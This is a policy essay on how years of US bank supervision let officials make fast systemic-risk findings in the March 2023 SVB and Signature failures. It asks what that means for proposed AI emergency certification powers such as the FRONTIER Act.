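# Continuous supervision and fast crisis findings: what banking shows about certifying an AI emergency

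## What is a rapid crisis finding, and why might it depend on years of supervision?

On 10 March 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest bank in the United States. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the 29th-largest. The US Treasury Secretary formally found that same day that winding up the two banks in the ordinary way would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, which allowed the government to protect every depositor at both. *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the length of the process at roughly two days.

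Officials may have been able to judge a whole financial system in only two days because they had spent years learning, through examiners, regular reports and tests, how these banks and others like them worked. If so, this matters for artificial intelligence, because American lawmakers are now drafting emergency powers over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and somebody will have to decide quickly when to use them.

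### Deposits, runs and the least-cost rule

A bank takes deposits, most of which customers may withdraw on demand, and puts most of the money into loans and securities. It cannot turn all of those into cash overnight at full price, but on most days it doesn't need to. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will, and the bank has to borrow heavily or sell assets at a loss to pay them. Depositors' fear can therefore cause the bank to fail.

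Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to join a bank run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays deposits at a failed bank up to a legal limit of $250,000. Depositors with more than that have good reason to withdraw the uninsured money early. GAO reports that about 88 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and 67 percent at Signature were uninsured when the banks failed. Many of the depositors were businesses with payrolls to meet.

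When a bank fails, the FDIC takes it over as receiver, in place of an ordinary bankruptcy. It runs what is left, sells what it can and pays the people with claims. Since 1991 the least-cost rule has required it to do this by the method that costs its insurance fund least. It must compare the alternatives at present value (future sums converted into today's money), use a realistic discount rate, and record its assumptions about such things as interest rates and how much the assets will fetch. It may not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would increase the fund's losses. Congress imposed the rule after the bank failures of the 1980s, when, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Bank Failures* (2026), regulators often let troubled banks stay open while the losses grew.

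So under the ordinary rule, large depositors can lose money. That is partly deliberate, since they are supposed to monitor their bank. But the least-cost calculation covers only the failing bank and the insurance fund. It leaves out depositors at other banks, who may see the losses and start a run of their own.

### The legal test

For that case there is an exception. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC may set the least-cost rule aside for a failed bank if the Treasury Secretary determines two things:

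- that following the rule "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability"; and
- that emergency action by the FDIC would avoid or mitigate those effects.

This is the systemic risk determination. The Secretary cannot make it alone. The FDIC's board and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must each recommend it in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of their members, and the Secretary must consult the President. (A separate procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, has the same name and deals with putting a financial company into receivership.)

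Most of the checks come after the determination. The Secretary has three days to notify two committees of Congress and explain the basis. GAO reviews every determination, and the banking industry repays any loss to the fund through a special charge. A 2026 law also requires the failed bank's own regulator to report to Congress within 90 days. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), that report must assess supervisory shortcomings.

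The test sets no numerical threshold, such as an amount of withdrawals or a count of failing banks. It requires forecasts of what would happen if the FDIC followed the rule and what would happen if it didn't. These forecasts are hard to check even in hindsight. GAO concluded that the 2023 intervention likely helped prevent further instability, but could not separate its effect from that of an emergency lending programme that the Federal Reserve announced at the same time.

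Congress left this room for judgement so that officials could move fast, but a fast finding can be wrong, and its speed is much easier to observe than its correctness. The Congressional Research Service warns of "itchy trigger fingers", meaning intervention before anyone has shown the need. It points out that two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation, that other banks might have survived the withdrawals, and that guaranteeing the uninsured deposits cost a projected $16.7 billion. The government has used the exception six times, five of them in the crisis of 2008–2009.

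### Supervision, and what officials hold in advance

Regulation, in the narrow sense, means general rules, such as a requirement that every bank of a certain kind hold a set amount of capital or file a particular form. Supervision is the ongoing oversight of individual firms by officials who can demand non-public information and use judgement in acting on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* (2018) treats the two as separate tools. It describes how supervisors monitor banks continuously through required reports and examinations, and keep staff permanently on site at certain large banks.

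In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal researcher Peter Wills identifies the same two core elements of supervision, information-gathering power and discretion. A supervisor can read a firm's internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. If the supervisor learns something worrying, it can offer informal guidance, require a change in practice or hold up a new product. A supervisor can therefore find a danger at one firm and deal with it there, while a rule-maker has to guess the danger in advance and write a rule for everybody.

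All this produces standing information, which is what a government holds, or can obtain at once through an existing channel, before a crisis begins. Officials collect crisis-time information after it begins. In March 2023, the balance sheets that banks had filed for the end of December were standing information, and the withdrawals that banks reported over the weekend were crisis-time information. The two categories overlap somewhat, because collecting crisis-time information can depend on earlier supervision. An examiner who calls a bank on a Saturday learns a new fact, but the examiner already knows whom to call and the bank is used to answering.

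### The argument

Written out in steps, the case for supervising first and certifying later runs like this:

1. An emergency finding is a forecast of what will happen under the ordinary rules and of whether emergency measures would help.
2. A sound forecast needs facts about particular firms, many of them non-public, and people who know how to read those facts.
3. When a crisis moves in days, officials cannot gather the facts and learn to read them from scratch.
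4. Continuous supervision gives officials the facts, the channels for updating them, and practice in reading them, before the crisis starts.
5. So fast findings in banking depend on continuous supervision.
6. An AI emergency would resemble a bank crisis in the ways that matter: the decisive facts would sit inside a few companies, and time would be short.
7. So a government that wants to certify an AI emergency within days must first supervise the companies continuously.

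Wills similarly argues that supervision can provide the early warning and rapid response that AI risks require. He is arguing for a style of regulation in general, and the steps above are narrower and easier to test.

The argument is weakest in the step from 4 to 5. Even if supervision supplies what a fast finding needs, other sources might supply it too. Officials can also read market prices and public filings, telephone people who know the industry, and reason from earlier crises, and in 2023 they did all of these. Alternatively, the loose legal test may explain most of the speed, since a standard with no threshold is quick to meet. If officials elsewhere made fast and defensible findings about firms they barely knew, supervision is helpful but not required. Cases where officials had years of access and were still slow or mistaken would show that access alone is not enough.

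Step 6 raises a separate problem. Bankers and their supervisors broadly agree on what to measure (capital, cash, deposits), but it is not at all clear that anyone can describe an AI company's condition in comparable terms.

### Where the time goes

"Fast" needs taking apart too. The time from the start of an emergency to a formal finding divides into four parts:

*T* = *noticing* + *collecting* + *interpreting* + *deciding*

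In practice the parts overlap, so the sum is an upper limit. Knowledge gained in advance acts on each of them differently.

The noticing stage runs from the start of the trouble until a responsible official learns of it. Advance knowledge shortens this stage by telling officials where to look. According to GAO, Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits were 70 to 80 percent of its total assets from 2018 to 2022, against a median of 31 to 41 percent at comparable banks, so anyone with those figures knew which bank to watch. Advance knowledge helps much less with kinds of trouble nobody has thought to monitor. Bank runs are also hard to hide, even without supervision, because depositors talk and share prices fall. A dangerous event during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company, might give outsiders no signal.

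Continuous supervision probably saves the most time in collecting information. Supervisors can record slow-changing facts, such as who a bank's depositors are and what securities it owns, months before a crisis. For fast-changing facts, such as the latest withdrawals, they can only prepare a working reporting channel, a common format and a duty to answer.

Supervision helps people interpret data, because a figure for withdrawals means little to someone who has never seen a normal week. FDIC and Federal Reserve staff also told GAO that they drew on past liquidity crises, when banks short of cash had cut back their lending. People can have this general knowledge of crises without having supervised the firm in question. Neither kind of knowledge covers a crisis with a new mechanism, and experience may then even mislead, since experienced people tend to see the last crisis again.

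The decision is mostly a matter of law and politics. Two boards must vote, and the President must hear the case. Officials can draft the papers beforehand, and good evidence may shorten the debate, but supervisory files can't settle whether stopping a possible panic is worth spending $16.7 billion and teaching depositors that they needn't be careful.

Invented figures show why the division matters. Suppose that officials without advance knowledge need one day to notice a problem, ten to collect information, five to interpret it and one to decide, for a total of 17 days. If advance knowledge cuts collecting to one day and interpreting to half a day, the total falls to 3.5 days. But if the decision takes ten days because the decision-makers disagree, the total is 12.5 days even with that knowledge. Supervision can therefore save weeks only when collecting and interpreting would otherwise have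 taken weeks.

### The AI equivalent

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training one.

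An AI emergency certification is a proposed formal government finding that an AI event or capability warrants emergency measures. It would be modeled on the systemic risk determination, with a written test, a named official who applies it, and a record that others can check later. The certification would be separate from the measures themselves, such as an order to shut a model down, and from a political declaration. When Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, the declaration had no legal effect because only the President has the power to declare one.

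No certification procedure of this kind appears to have become law in the United States by early December 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post of 23 November, compared California's plan, the outline of a federal SAFE AI Act, and an updated FRONTIER Act, none of which had passed. The post covers only American proposals, so it doesn't show whether other governments have such a procedure. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it deemed too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

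A 2025 California law gave companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025). Those reports could help officials notice an emergency, but officials would still have to determine that one exists. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that the governor-elect promised to move on legislation from January. Bureau of AI found no statement of what evidence would meet either California's "emergency" standard or the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard.

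The provision most similar to the bank finding is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines the underlying risk as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model takes one of several listed actions, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Secretary would have to put the factual basis in writing and, as in banking, notify Congress within three days. The bank test needs two boards and a consultation with the President, but the bill would allow a quicker decision with one less check, because a single official would decide after consulting a subordinate who has no veto.

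Unlike the banking test, the bill also addresses the shortage of time by letting the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and before any technical assessment exists. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires the full finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed on a new finding. Officials could therefore collect and interpret much of the information after the government has acted. This is a real alternative to years of supervision, but the preliminary determination still needs some basis, and a mistaken order could stop a company's work for weeks while officials check whether it was justified.

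## What does a bank supervisor know before a crisis begins?

Supervisors know a lot about the largest American banks before a crisis begins. A dedicated team reads each bank's management reports all year, and supervisors receive detailed figures on its cash and funding every working day. For a bank with $1 billion in assets, they have a quarterly balance sheet and the findings of an examination that may be more than a year old. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature fell somewhere in between.

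Three federal agencies supervise banks, alongside state regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins 2020) counted 1,060 banks under the OCC, 736 under the Federal Reserve and 3,242 under the FDIC. The Federal Reserve also supervises bank holding companies, which own banks. In March 2023, the Federal Reserve was Silicon Valley Bank's federal supervisor and the FDIC was Signature's. Each of the two boards that had to vote therefore had its own staff's files on one of the failed banks.

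### Examination teams

In a traditional bank examination, examiners arrive, test loans and accounts, judge the bank's condition as of a certain date, and leave. Most banks still have this kind of examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if they have less than $3 billion in assets and meet some other conditions.

In the 1990s regulators decided that point-in-time examinations were too slow for the biggest banks. GAO explained in *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000) that these banks could change their risks so quickly that examiners learned little about their current state by testing old transactions. The OCC formally set up a large-bank programme in 1995, with resident examiners who worked at the bank throughout the year, and the Federal Reserve set up its own in 1997. By September 1999 each programme covered about 30 institutions.

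When the schedule changed, so did the examiners' task. Before, they checked the balance sheet by going through individual loans and accounts. Now they mostly tested whether the bank's own risk controls worked. This lets a small team cover an enormous firm, but it also makes the team depend on figures the bank produces. One challenge GAO listed was that the bank's systems might influence examiners' judgement too much. Examiners might scrutinize some operations only by reading the bank's internal audit reports.

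The fullest public account of supervisors' daily work is *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who interviewed supervisors there and analysed internal time records. They found that in 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity (the ability to make payments when due), added about nine per firm, so roughly 20 people supervised a company that might employ more than 200,000.

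Bank supervisors spend much of their time in meetings. The head of the team meets with the chief executive and the board, the financial analysts meet with the chief financial officer, and other members meet with the heads of business lines, the chief operating officer and the risk management staff. Team members often ask several people at the bank the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

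The team also reads the firm's internal reports. It may request any report or data the firm produces, and in practice it gets daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, plus access to the firm's reporting systems. The papers that go to senior managers and directors are especially useful because they are evidence of what those people knew when they made a decision. Nobody can study all of this closely, so teams mostly look for changes from the previous report and follow those up.

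The work runs on a yearly cycle:

1. The team assesses the main risks at the firm.
2. It writes a supervision plan for the year, which the firm does not see. For the largest firms a Federal Reserve committee sets the priorities and discusses the plan with the team twice a year.
3. It monitors the firm continuously, and looks harder at selected issues through special data requests or formal examinations.
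4. It draws the year's work together into a proposed rating, which more senior officials review.

Formal examinations take up a minority of supervisors' time. In 2014, the equivalent of 189 full-time staff worked on these firms. Only 25 worked on examinations of single firms, while 30 worked on programmes covering many firms and 21 on less formal inquiries into particular issues. The remaining 113 did routine monitoring and other work, some of which wasn't supervision.

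When a team finds a weakness, it usually sends the bank's board a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand to fix something within a reasonable time. The New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to its largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014, along with 160 of a more urgent kind. The ones that firms resolved took an average of 1.4 years to resolve. So at any time, officials have a long list of known, unfixed problems at each big bank. That list is a good place to start looking in a crisis, but it doesn't by itself show which problem could bring the bank down.

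Being based at the bank may matter less than the term "resident examiner" suggests. Teams for the largest New York firms spent about 90 percent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55 percent in 2014 itself. By then they could reach the banks' internal systems remotely, and the New York Fed was moving them into its own offices so that they would share more information and stay more independent. In a review published as OCC (2013), a panel of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore gave the OCC similar advice about its roughly 620 large-bank examiners. The OCC still keeps examiners at the banks. Its page *Large and Global Financial Institutions* describes a continuous on-site presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent.

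Individual examiners also move on. The Federal Reserve limits members of these teams to five years at one firm, with some exceptions, and team heads in New York averaged only about 2.3 years. (Sanneh reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026) that the FDIC has no rotation rule for the case managers on its supervisory teams.) The knowledge built up over years that is supposed to make fast findings possible is therefore mostly in the team's files and habits, and in people who have moved to other banks' teams. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because no one has to study one firm for a decade.

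### Quarterly balance sheets

Every insured bank files a Call Report each quarter, a detailed statement of its balance sheet and income. It covers loans by type, with the amounts overdue, and deposits by kind, including an estimate of uninsured deposits at banks with $1 billion or more in assets. It also gives the bank's securities at both amortised cost (roughly, what the bank paid) and market value. The difference matters a great deal if the bank has to sell:

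*unrealised loss* = *amortised cost* − *market value*

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and holds bonds with an amortised cost of $100 billion that would now sell for $85 billion. It can carry on for years if it never sells them, but selling them all would produce a $15 billion loss and wipe out its capital.

Most banks have 30 days after the end of the quarter to file the report. The chief financial officer signs it and directors attest to it. The agencies run automated checks for inconsistent entries, and examiners can compare the figures with the bank's books. Holding companies with at least $3 billion in assets file an equivalent report, the FR Y-9C. It is due 40 days after most quarters and 45 days after the end of the year, and it also covers parts of the group outside the bank, such as a securities dealer.

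Call Reports are public, and so is most of the FR Y-9C. That weakens the argument that a fast finding depends on supervision, since a journalist or a hedge fund can calculate the same unrealised loss without visiting the bank. To get these figures, a government needs a law requiring banks to report in a common format and a way to catch errors. Examiners probably make banks report more honestly, but a reporting law would provide most of the information even without resident teams.

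The figures are old by the time anyone reads them, though. If a report covers a period of *p* days and arrives after a delay of *d* days, the age of the newest data in officials' hands always lies between two limits:

*d* ≤ *age* ≤ *d* + *p*

For the Call Report, *d* is 30 and *p* is about 91, so the newest figures are between 30 and about 121 days old. On 10 March 2023 they were 69 days old. Figures this old are useless for following a run, but supervisors can still use them to find other banks with the same kind of balance sheet.

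### Cash, day by day

The liquidity report FR 2052a is much more current. It shows what a banking group owns, owes and expects to pay or receive, by maturity and type of counterparty, for the whole group and its major legal entities. Analysts in the New York Fed's liquidity department review these data, and their findings can lead the firm's supervisory team to question the bank.

How often a group files depends on its size and funding. Under the categories that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019, the largest and most international groups file every business day, as do some other large groups that rely heavily on short-term market funding. These daily reports arrive with a delay of about two business days, so officials should have Wednesday's figures by Friday evening. The remaining groups with at least $100 billion in assets file monthly, with a delay of around ten days. Silicon Valley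 Bank's parent filed monthly, so its newest regular figures could be about 40 days old.

These data let officials estimate how long a bank could keep paying:

*days of survival* = *assets it can turn into cash* ÷ *net outflow per day*

A bank with $40 billion of such assets lasts ten days if it loses $4 billion a day, and two days if it loses $20 billion a day. The report provides good figures for the assets, but before a run, the outflow figure is an assumption about how frightened depositors will behave. Reports from calm months may be a poor guide to that behavior. Once a run begins, daily reports help replace the assumption with a measurement, but monthly reports are too infrequent to help.

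FR 2052a is confidential, so it is a better example than the Call Report of information that officials have and the market lacks. It requires continuing power over the firm, common definitions and a staff that works with the data every week, though it doesn't strictly require a resident examiner.

### Stress tests and comparisons across banks

A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital under a specified adverse scenario, for instance a recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. The Federal Reserve collects the data on form FR Y-14 from groups with at least $100 billion in assets. One part arrives monthly and covers individual mortgages and credit card accounts. Another arrives quarterly and covers business loans, securities and trading positions, and a yearly part includes the banks' own projections. The Federal Reserve checks the submissions and puts the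 data through its own models. Leaving out taxes and other adjustments, the result is:

*capital ratio after stress* = (*starting capital* + *income before losses* − *losses*) ÷ *risk-weighted assets*

Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of capital has a capital ratio of 12 percent. If it earned $6 billion and lost $16 billion during the scenario, it would end with $14 billion of capital, a ratio of 7 percent. It would pass, because the basic regulatory minimum for the highest-quality capital is 4.5 percent.

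A stress test measures solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets would still exceed its debts by enough. It doesn't track deposit withdrawals. In a crisis, the underlying data may be more useful than the published result, because officials can use the data to answer new questions. When the pandemic made the 2020 scenario outdated, the Federal Reserve ran three further scenarios on data it already had and published the results that June. This was faster than collecting all the data again, but it still took months.

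In other programmes, supervisors examine one issue at many banks together, which they call a horizontal review. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's yearly review of capital planning covered 33 firms, and similar programmes covered liquidity and preparations for failure. In another joint programme, examiners review large loans that several banks share, so that they treat the same borrower consistently at each bank. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, about half the New York teams' work was on such projects, and specialists from different teams met roughly weekly to compare what they were seeing.

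Knowledge of risk across firms bears most directly on a systemic risk determination, because a supervisor can know the failing bank in detail without knowing what its failure would do to others. As early as 2000, GAO listed awareness of industry-wide risk as a challenge for programmes that examined one institution at a time. The New York Fed reorganised its supervisors in 2011, after the financial crisis, partly to give them a better view across firms.

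### Ratings and plans for failure

Supervisors summarize what they know about a bank in a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors score each component, then use judgement to set the overall score rather than averaging the six. Holding companies have separate ratings.

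In a crisis, an official who has never read a bank's file can use its rating to get a quick idea of how worried the examiners were at their last review. The Federal Reserve also considers the rating when deciding which of its emergency loans a bank may have. But supervisors normally settle a rating once per examination cycle, so it can easily be a year out of date unless someone has changed it since.

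Resolution plans come closer to what the legal test requires. A large banking group must describe how it could fail and be wound up in an orderly way, including which operations have to continue and which legal entities perform them. The biggest American groups file every two years and others every three, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve review the plans. The FDIC also collects plans for large insured banks. A good plan therefore provides part of the Treasury Secretary's forecast in advance, but little about how depositors elsewhere would react.

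Not all regulators trust the process. In September 2026 Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, voted against the agencies' joint response to American Express's resolution plan. He complained that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them, Newsroom America reported in *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026). Gould also thinks regulators have pushed banks too far towards structuring themselves for failure rather than for lending.

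The table lists each source and the age of the newest data officials have from it. For periodic reports, the age is calculated from the filing delay using the formula above.

| Source | How often it arrives | Age of the newest data | Crisis question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal management reports, read by a dedicated team | Daily to quarterly | Often a few days | How does this bank make money, and what do its managers know? |
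| FR 2052a, largest groups | Every business day | 2 to 3 business days | Is cash draining away now? |
| FR 2052a, other groups over $100 billion | Monthly | About 10 to 40 days | How long could the bank withstand a run? |
| FR Y-14, individual consumer loans | Monthly | About 30 to 60 days | Which borrowers would default in a recession? |
| FR Y-14, business loans, securities and trading | Quarterly | About 45 to 145 days | Would the bank stay solvent under a given shock? |
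| Call Report | Quarterly | 30 to about 120 days | Which banks have similar weaknesses? |
| FR Y-9C | Quarterly | 40 to about 135 days | What would happen to the rest of the group? |
| Horizontal reviews | Usually yearly | Months | Is the problem common to many banks? |
| CAMELS rating | Usually every 12 or 18 months | Up to a year or more | How worried were examiners at the last review? |
| Resolution plan | Every 2 or 3 years | Up to about 3 years | Could the FDIC wind the bank up in the ordinary way? |

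The most up-to-date sources cover only the largest groups. For most of the roughly 5,000 banks that Perkins counted, officials had only the Call Report, the last examination and its rating. This is one reason they have to telephone people when trouble spreads beyond the largest groups.

### The law behind the information

The law requires banks to hand all this over, even without a court order. The U.S. Code lets federal examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the Bank Holding Company Act lets the Federal Reserve collect information from parent companies.

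Giving a bank supervisor false information can bring severe penalties. A bank that knowingly or recklessly files a false report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million (before adjustment for inflation) or 1 percent of its assets, whichever is less, for each day it leaves the report uncorrected. Anyone who makes a false entry in order to deceive regulators can go to prison for up to 30 years. These penalties discourage lying, but they can't ensure that a report is right, because an honest bank may misunderstand its own risks.

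Confidentiality also supports the system by letting bankers admit a weakness without revealing it to competitors or to people suing them, and without starting a run. Examination reports, ratings and most demands to fix problems are secret, and a bank may not publish its own rating. If a bank gives its supervisor a document covered by lawyer-client privilege, it keeps that privilege against everyone else. However, this secrecy means outsiders can rarely check whether supervisors understood the information they had.

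Secrecy now also affects where the information is kept. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agencies said they would restrict sending and storing the most sensitive material, use alternatives such as reading it at the bank, and tell banks within 72 hours if their data had been compromised. Documents read at the bank still count as standing information if examiners can get back to them at once. But an official in Washington who wants one at midnight on a Saturday will depend on the bank's cooperation or on an examiner's memory of it.

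### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The agencies have been narrowing supervision since 2025. That October, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division would shrink from an authorised headcount of nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reported that the cuts would come mainly through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures.

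Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and Bowman's predecessor in the post, argued that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act swiftly and forcefully, and said it had taken nearly a decade to build capacity. The same AFP story, Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025), placed the cuts in Bowman's division in Washington. Most examination teams belong to the regional Reserve Banks (New York alone had about 675 supervisory staff in 2014), so the plan does not remove a third of the people watching individual banks. But the Washington division helps coordinate work across the largest firms, so the cuts may weaken the system-wide view that a crisis finding needs most.

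In June 2026, Gould told a House committee that the OCC's reforms for community banks included ending fixed examination requirements and limiting the number of workdays an examination may take. In September, Sanneh reported in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026) that Gould was capping the days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. Sanneh also reported, in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026), that a new housing law lets as many as 188 more community banks move to the 18-month examination cycle.

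Gould's case is partly about cost. The number of banks with less than $1 billion in assets has halved, which he blames on misguided policies after 2008, and Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026) gives the OCC's estimate that its recent actions have freed $64 billion of capital for community banks. Gould also argues that trying to eliminate risk in banks drove financial activity into less regulated places, where it is harder to monitor. Critics don't always answer this argument. If he is right, tighter supervision of banks could leave officials knowing less about the financial system as a whole.

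The rules on what examiners may criticise are also changing. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards "material financial risks" and limit supervisory lookbacks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the regulators wanted to shift attention to such risks and away from process and documentation. In American Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas*, Gould complains of a "cite everything" culture after 2008, and the 1,340 demands for attention in New York make that complaint easier to understand.

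Critics reply that trouble starts with weak processes. *Reducing Supervision of Banks Endangers Depositors and Economic Growth* (Basil, 2026), written for the advocacy group Better Markets, argues that the new approach would make supervisors wait until losses were close and it was too late to prevent them. Basil also criticizes a Federal Reserve policy that lets a bank's internal auditors decide when the bank has fixed a problem that supervisors found, provided that supervisors have no material concerns about the auditors. Basil argues that auditors who missed the problem in the first place have shown themselves unreliable. Under this policy, a problem marked "resolved" in the crisis file may have been judged fixed only by the bank's own staff.

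One of Basil's examples is weaker because it involves a bank that the OCC did not supervise. The OCC proposed to apply its strictest risk-management standards only to banks with more than $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion, which would cut the number covered from 38 to 8. Basil points out that Silicon Valley Bank had only a little over $200 billion when it failed. The OCC's standards never applied to that bank, but its failure does show that a bank far below the new threshold can cause a systemic problem.

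In 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed changes to its stress tests. It would average each bank's results over two years, so that capital requirements would vary less, and publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. That November, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted a letter to the Federal Reserve's chair that listed "undermining stress tests" among regulators' recent steps. The likely worry about publication is that a bank that knows the model can choose holdings that do well in it. Averaging would change how the Federal Reserve uses the results, but officials would still have the same data in a crisis.

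On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies agree on common standards, announced the latest change to CAMELS, which it called the first comprehensive revision in 30 years (FFIEC, 2026). The six components remain, but scores will depend on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risks. Bowman, who chairs the council, said clear and specific factors would help supervisors and banks focus.

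During the consultation, banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the term "material financial risk" was legally ambiguous, as Campbell reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). The industry wanted the council to go further, with sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps no management score at all, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Rossi (2026) objected to the draft for the opposite reason in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, arguing that paying less attention to management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The management score is the least measurable of the six CAMELS scores and the one outsiders would find hardest to reconstruct from public figures.

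The revision is a recommendation that each agency still has to adopt. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing system until then, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

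## What did officials rely on during the weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023?

Officials relied mainly on information they collected that weekend, much of it by contacting banks they already supervised. They also used ten-week-old balance sheets, market prices, accounts from companies and what they knew of earlier crises. GAO's list of evidence for the finding doesn't include stress tests, which are supposed to help explain how officials reached it so quickly.

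GAO has examined the weekend twice, first in *Bank Regulation* (2023), published less than seven weeks after the finding, and then in a fuller review in January 2025. Both times it read the agencies' memorandums and interviewed their staff, but in 2023 it did not evaluate the agencies' analyses or conclusions. Its accounts are therefore good evidence of what officials looked at, but weaker evidence of which facts changed their minds.

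### From Wednesday's announcement to Monday morning

The trouble became public on Wednesday 8 March, when Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. The same day Silvergate, a California bank closely tied to the cryptocurrency industry, announced that it would liquidate itself.

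On Thursday the parent's shares crashed when the market opened, and by the end of the day customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion. That was about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits and nearly three times its capital, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the work of the central bank's inspector general. On Friday customers asked for another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay. The share of deposits that customers withdrew or tried to withdraw in two days was:

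(42 + 100) ÷ 166 ≈ 0.855

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days in 2008 and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over sixteen, or roughly $1.2 billion a day at each bank. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw about 35 times that much on Thursday 9 March alone.

That evening the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that the bank might fail. The heads of the two agencies and the Treasury began informally discussing whether its failure would have systemic consequences.

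California closed Silicon Valley Bank at 11:15 on Friday morning, and the FDIC at first followed the ordinary rule. It moved the insured deposits into a temporary bank and said it would pay uninsured depositors an advance on their claims, perhaps as early as Monday. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met the heads of the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC. Meanwhile a run had started at Signature, where customers asked within hours to withdraw $18.6 billion, about 20 percent of its deposits. In the late afternoon the Federal Reserve told the FDIC that Signature was overdrawn. The Federal Reserve then kept its payment system open until 11:30 p.m. instead of 7 p.m., and the New York Fed lent Signature $5.6 billion to get it through the night.

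Only on Saturday did staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve start working together on a possible recommendation. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had staff begin a draft memorandum. At 8:15 that evening the FDIC began looking for a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank. Most of the formal steps came on Sunday afternoon:

| Sunday 12 March, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
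| 10:30 a.m. | Yellen says on television that regulators are working on a policy for depositors and that Treasury isn't considering a bailout of the banks' owners |
| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve's Board meets and approves a recommendation |
| 3:30 p.m. | Deadline for bids for Silicon Valley Bank |
| 5:00–5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves its recommendation |
| About 5:30 p.m. | New York closes Signature |
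| By 5:45 p.m. | Treasury has both written recommendations |
| 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves the determinations for both banks |
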